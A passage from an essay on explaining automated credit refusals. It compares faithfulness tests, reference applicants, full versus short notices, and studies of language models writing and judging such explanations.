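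They advise choosing a test by what the explanation is for, and publishing the choice with the reasons for it. They argue that the tests disagree because requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't specify what the explanation means. A list of inputs might mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. The explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purposes can help settle which meaning to test.

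US lenders must send refused applicants a notice giving the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to compare the applicant with an approved reference applicant, then naming the factors with the largest contributions. Their illustration used a strong reference applicant, at the 75th percentile on each input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. A notice should explain why the lender refused applicants instead of approving them, and show them where they fell short. One example method in the official guidance also compares applicants with people at or just above the passing score.

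The choice of comparison matters to the refused applicant. An applicant with an income of £36,000 and a debt ratio of 32.5% scores exactly 45. Compared with that person, the refused applicant loses three points for income and three for debt, which together are the six points they needed. Compared with the average applicant, they lose five and four, a total of nine.

### A full account or a short one

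For the original lender, a full account can be short: "You scored 39 and needed 45. Each extra £1,000 of income adds half a point, and each percentage point off your debt ratio adds 0.4." A reader can work out from this that an application with an income of £40,000 and the same debts would fail, and that one with £42,000 would succeed. The sentence about a debt ratio of 25% is shorter, but a reader can't work out either result from it. In a prediction task, readers given the full account should do much better.

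With forty inputs, a full explanation would be too long for most people, and the instruments conflict on what to cut. Detailed and complete explanations score higher on the satisfaction scale, and readers of the Reddit answers also preferred explanations with more causes. But Hoffman and colleagues warn that too much detail can overwhelm people and stop them asking questions.

Shortening an explanation has its own risks, as an example from Shanklin and colleagues shows. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add four units to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add three units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the four units equally, giving each factor two. A notice with room for two reasons then names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the omitted factors would remove all four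 units, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the difference each makes on its own would fix this notice but not every notice. If a lender imposes the same penalty for either of two problems and an applicant has both, correcting one changes nothing, so this ranking would give both zero weight. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to rank factors that interact. Listing all four factors would avoid the problem here and add two lines to the notice. A lender that has to shorten the list should at least tell applicants that other factors contributed.

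### One purpose or several

A lender that does not know why an applicant wants an explanation has to choose between one that serves a single purpose very well and one that serves several fairly well.

In the FCA's results, people judged decisions correctly four percentage points more often with the data-centric explanation than with the combination, but correctly chose what to change about 17 points less often. If a correct answer is worth the same in both tasks, these results imply that the data-centric explanation is better overall only when more than about four-fifths of recipients want to contest their decision.

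But the answer depends on which mistakes the lender makes. When the algorithm had ignored a relevant feature, the data-centric explanation was 15 points better, an advantage nearly as large as its disadvantage in the other task. It would then be better overall if slightly more than half of recipients wanted to contest the decision. A wrongful refusal that nobody challenges may also do more harm than a poor choice of what to change, which would further favour the data-centric explanation.

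An average score also hides which applicants are worse off. If an applicant's true debt ratio is 25% but the lender has recorded a different figure, the applicant needs to see that figure. A letter that omits it doesn't help this applicant, even if it is better for most others. Giving the figures first and then letting applicants choose a question would avoid some of these trade-offs. A lender should test this approach separately for each purpose, because a single score could hide a failure at one of them.

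### A faithful account or a persuasive one

People might rate the letter blaming unstable employment as more satisfying than the attribution of −5 and −4. But the letter fails a faithfulness test, because changing the applicant's employment history leaves the score at 39. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate dimensions for this reason, and warns that an unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence in a model.

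People can also prefer explanations that are less useful to them. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment by Zana Buçinca and co-workers in which people trusted one decision aid more and rated it more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other. The FCA's participants were more confident with the explanations that made them worse at spotting faulty logic. The shopping platform's purpose sentence reduced enquiries without revealing any mistake.

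Faithfulness should probably be a minimum requirement, and the choice among explanations that meet it should depend on how well recipients do at their own task. Averaging the measures would be a poor solution, because a very popular false explanation could score higher than a dull true one. Satisfaction still deserves some weight, since people may not read or use an explanation they dislike, but it should decide only between explanations that are about equally useful.

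Even this order doesn't protect applicants from explanations that are accurate but incomplete. "Your debt ratio was above average" is accurate, and a comprehensiveness test, which measures faithfulness, would confirm that debt affected the score. But an applicant who reads only that sentence may cut their debt ratio to the average, which would not be enough. Detecting this problem requires also testing what applicants plan to do after reading the explanation.

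### Explanations written by language models

Language models make the conflict between faithful and persuasive explanations more pressing, because they can write a convincing reason for almost any decision. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three language models could explain credit decisions. Using 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 inputs each, the researchers trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. They then calculated which inputs mattered most in 500 cases.

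When GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the correct ranking of inputs, they made one error reproducing it in 3,000 runs, changing "2 Years" to "2 Months" in the name of an input about missed payments. The researchers then withheld the ranking and gave the language models only the applicant's details, the loan's outcome and the predicted risk. When asked for the four most important inputs, the models got between 6% and 23% of them right on average. With two worked examples, this rose to between 18% and 52%.

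Choosing four of the 24 inputs at random would get 17% right. Without examples, three of the six combinations of language model and credit model did worse. The language models were probably naming inputs that usually matter in lending, whether or not these credit models relied on them. Such an explanation might sound sensible to a loan officer and still be wrong about the decision.

Geng and colleagues conclude that language models should narrate attributions, not replace them. The case against replacing attributions is well supported, but the experiment did not test narration. The language models only had to copy a list of names and wrote no prose, so they had no chance to exaggerate a cause or turn an attribution into bad advice. Without a ranking, they failed partly because they saw only one applicant's details and predicted risk, which are not enough to determine what a credit model relied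 on. A language model that could rerun the credit model with changed inputs would be much better able to determine this, but the study did not test one.

Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) did have language models write the prose in an earlier project, *illuMinaTE*. They began with a model that predicted whether students would pass an online course, and used standard methods to find the inputs that mattered. A language model then selected causes by following a theory from philosophy or social science. In one prompt, they asked for abnormal, recent causes that the student could control, and in another they asked for a contrast with what might have happened. They used a final prompt to turn the selection into brief advice.

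The prompt affected whether the explanations kept to the evidence. With a basic contrastive prompt, 45% to 65% of them relied solely on the results of the method that had found the important inputs. When the prompt made the language model rephrase the question first, about 99% did. GPT-4o made most of these judgements, including those of its own explanations, although it had agreed with human experts about 95% of the time on a smaller set.

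The researchers then asked 114 university students to imagine that the explanations were about their own courses. The students preferred the language models' explanations to the standard ones 89.52% of the time. The preference is real but weaker than it looks, because each choice included three explanations from language models and one standard one, so random choices would have produced 75%. Ratings did not differ significantly between the theories, so the students may have liked readable advice more than any particular way of selecting causes.

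Swamy and colleagues also report that the actions students chose would have improved performance by 14% to 21% on average, depending on which method identified the important inputs. No student carried out these actions. The researchers changed the inputs of simulated students and used a model to predict the result. This assumes that the inputs cause success rather than merely accompany it. The advice to earn £7,500 more was unreliable because it made the same assumption.

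Language models now often judge explanations as well as write them. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners, who all said automated judges and scores were popular for measuring explanation quality or for similar work. Those in industry said they almost always used them for open-ended text because human ratings took too long. Participants found the scores hard to interpret, and one said that what counts as a good explanation depends on the task.

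One participant, a professor, has people rate a small sample and compares their ratings with the automated scores before relying on the scores for the rest. A lender could check its letters the same way, provided that the human check includes asking applicants what they would do next. If people and language models both give fluent writing higher ratings, their agreement would not show that the letters are faithful or useful.
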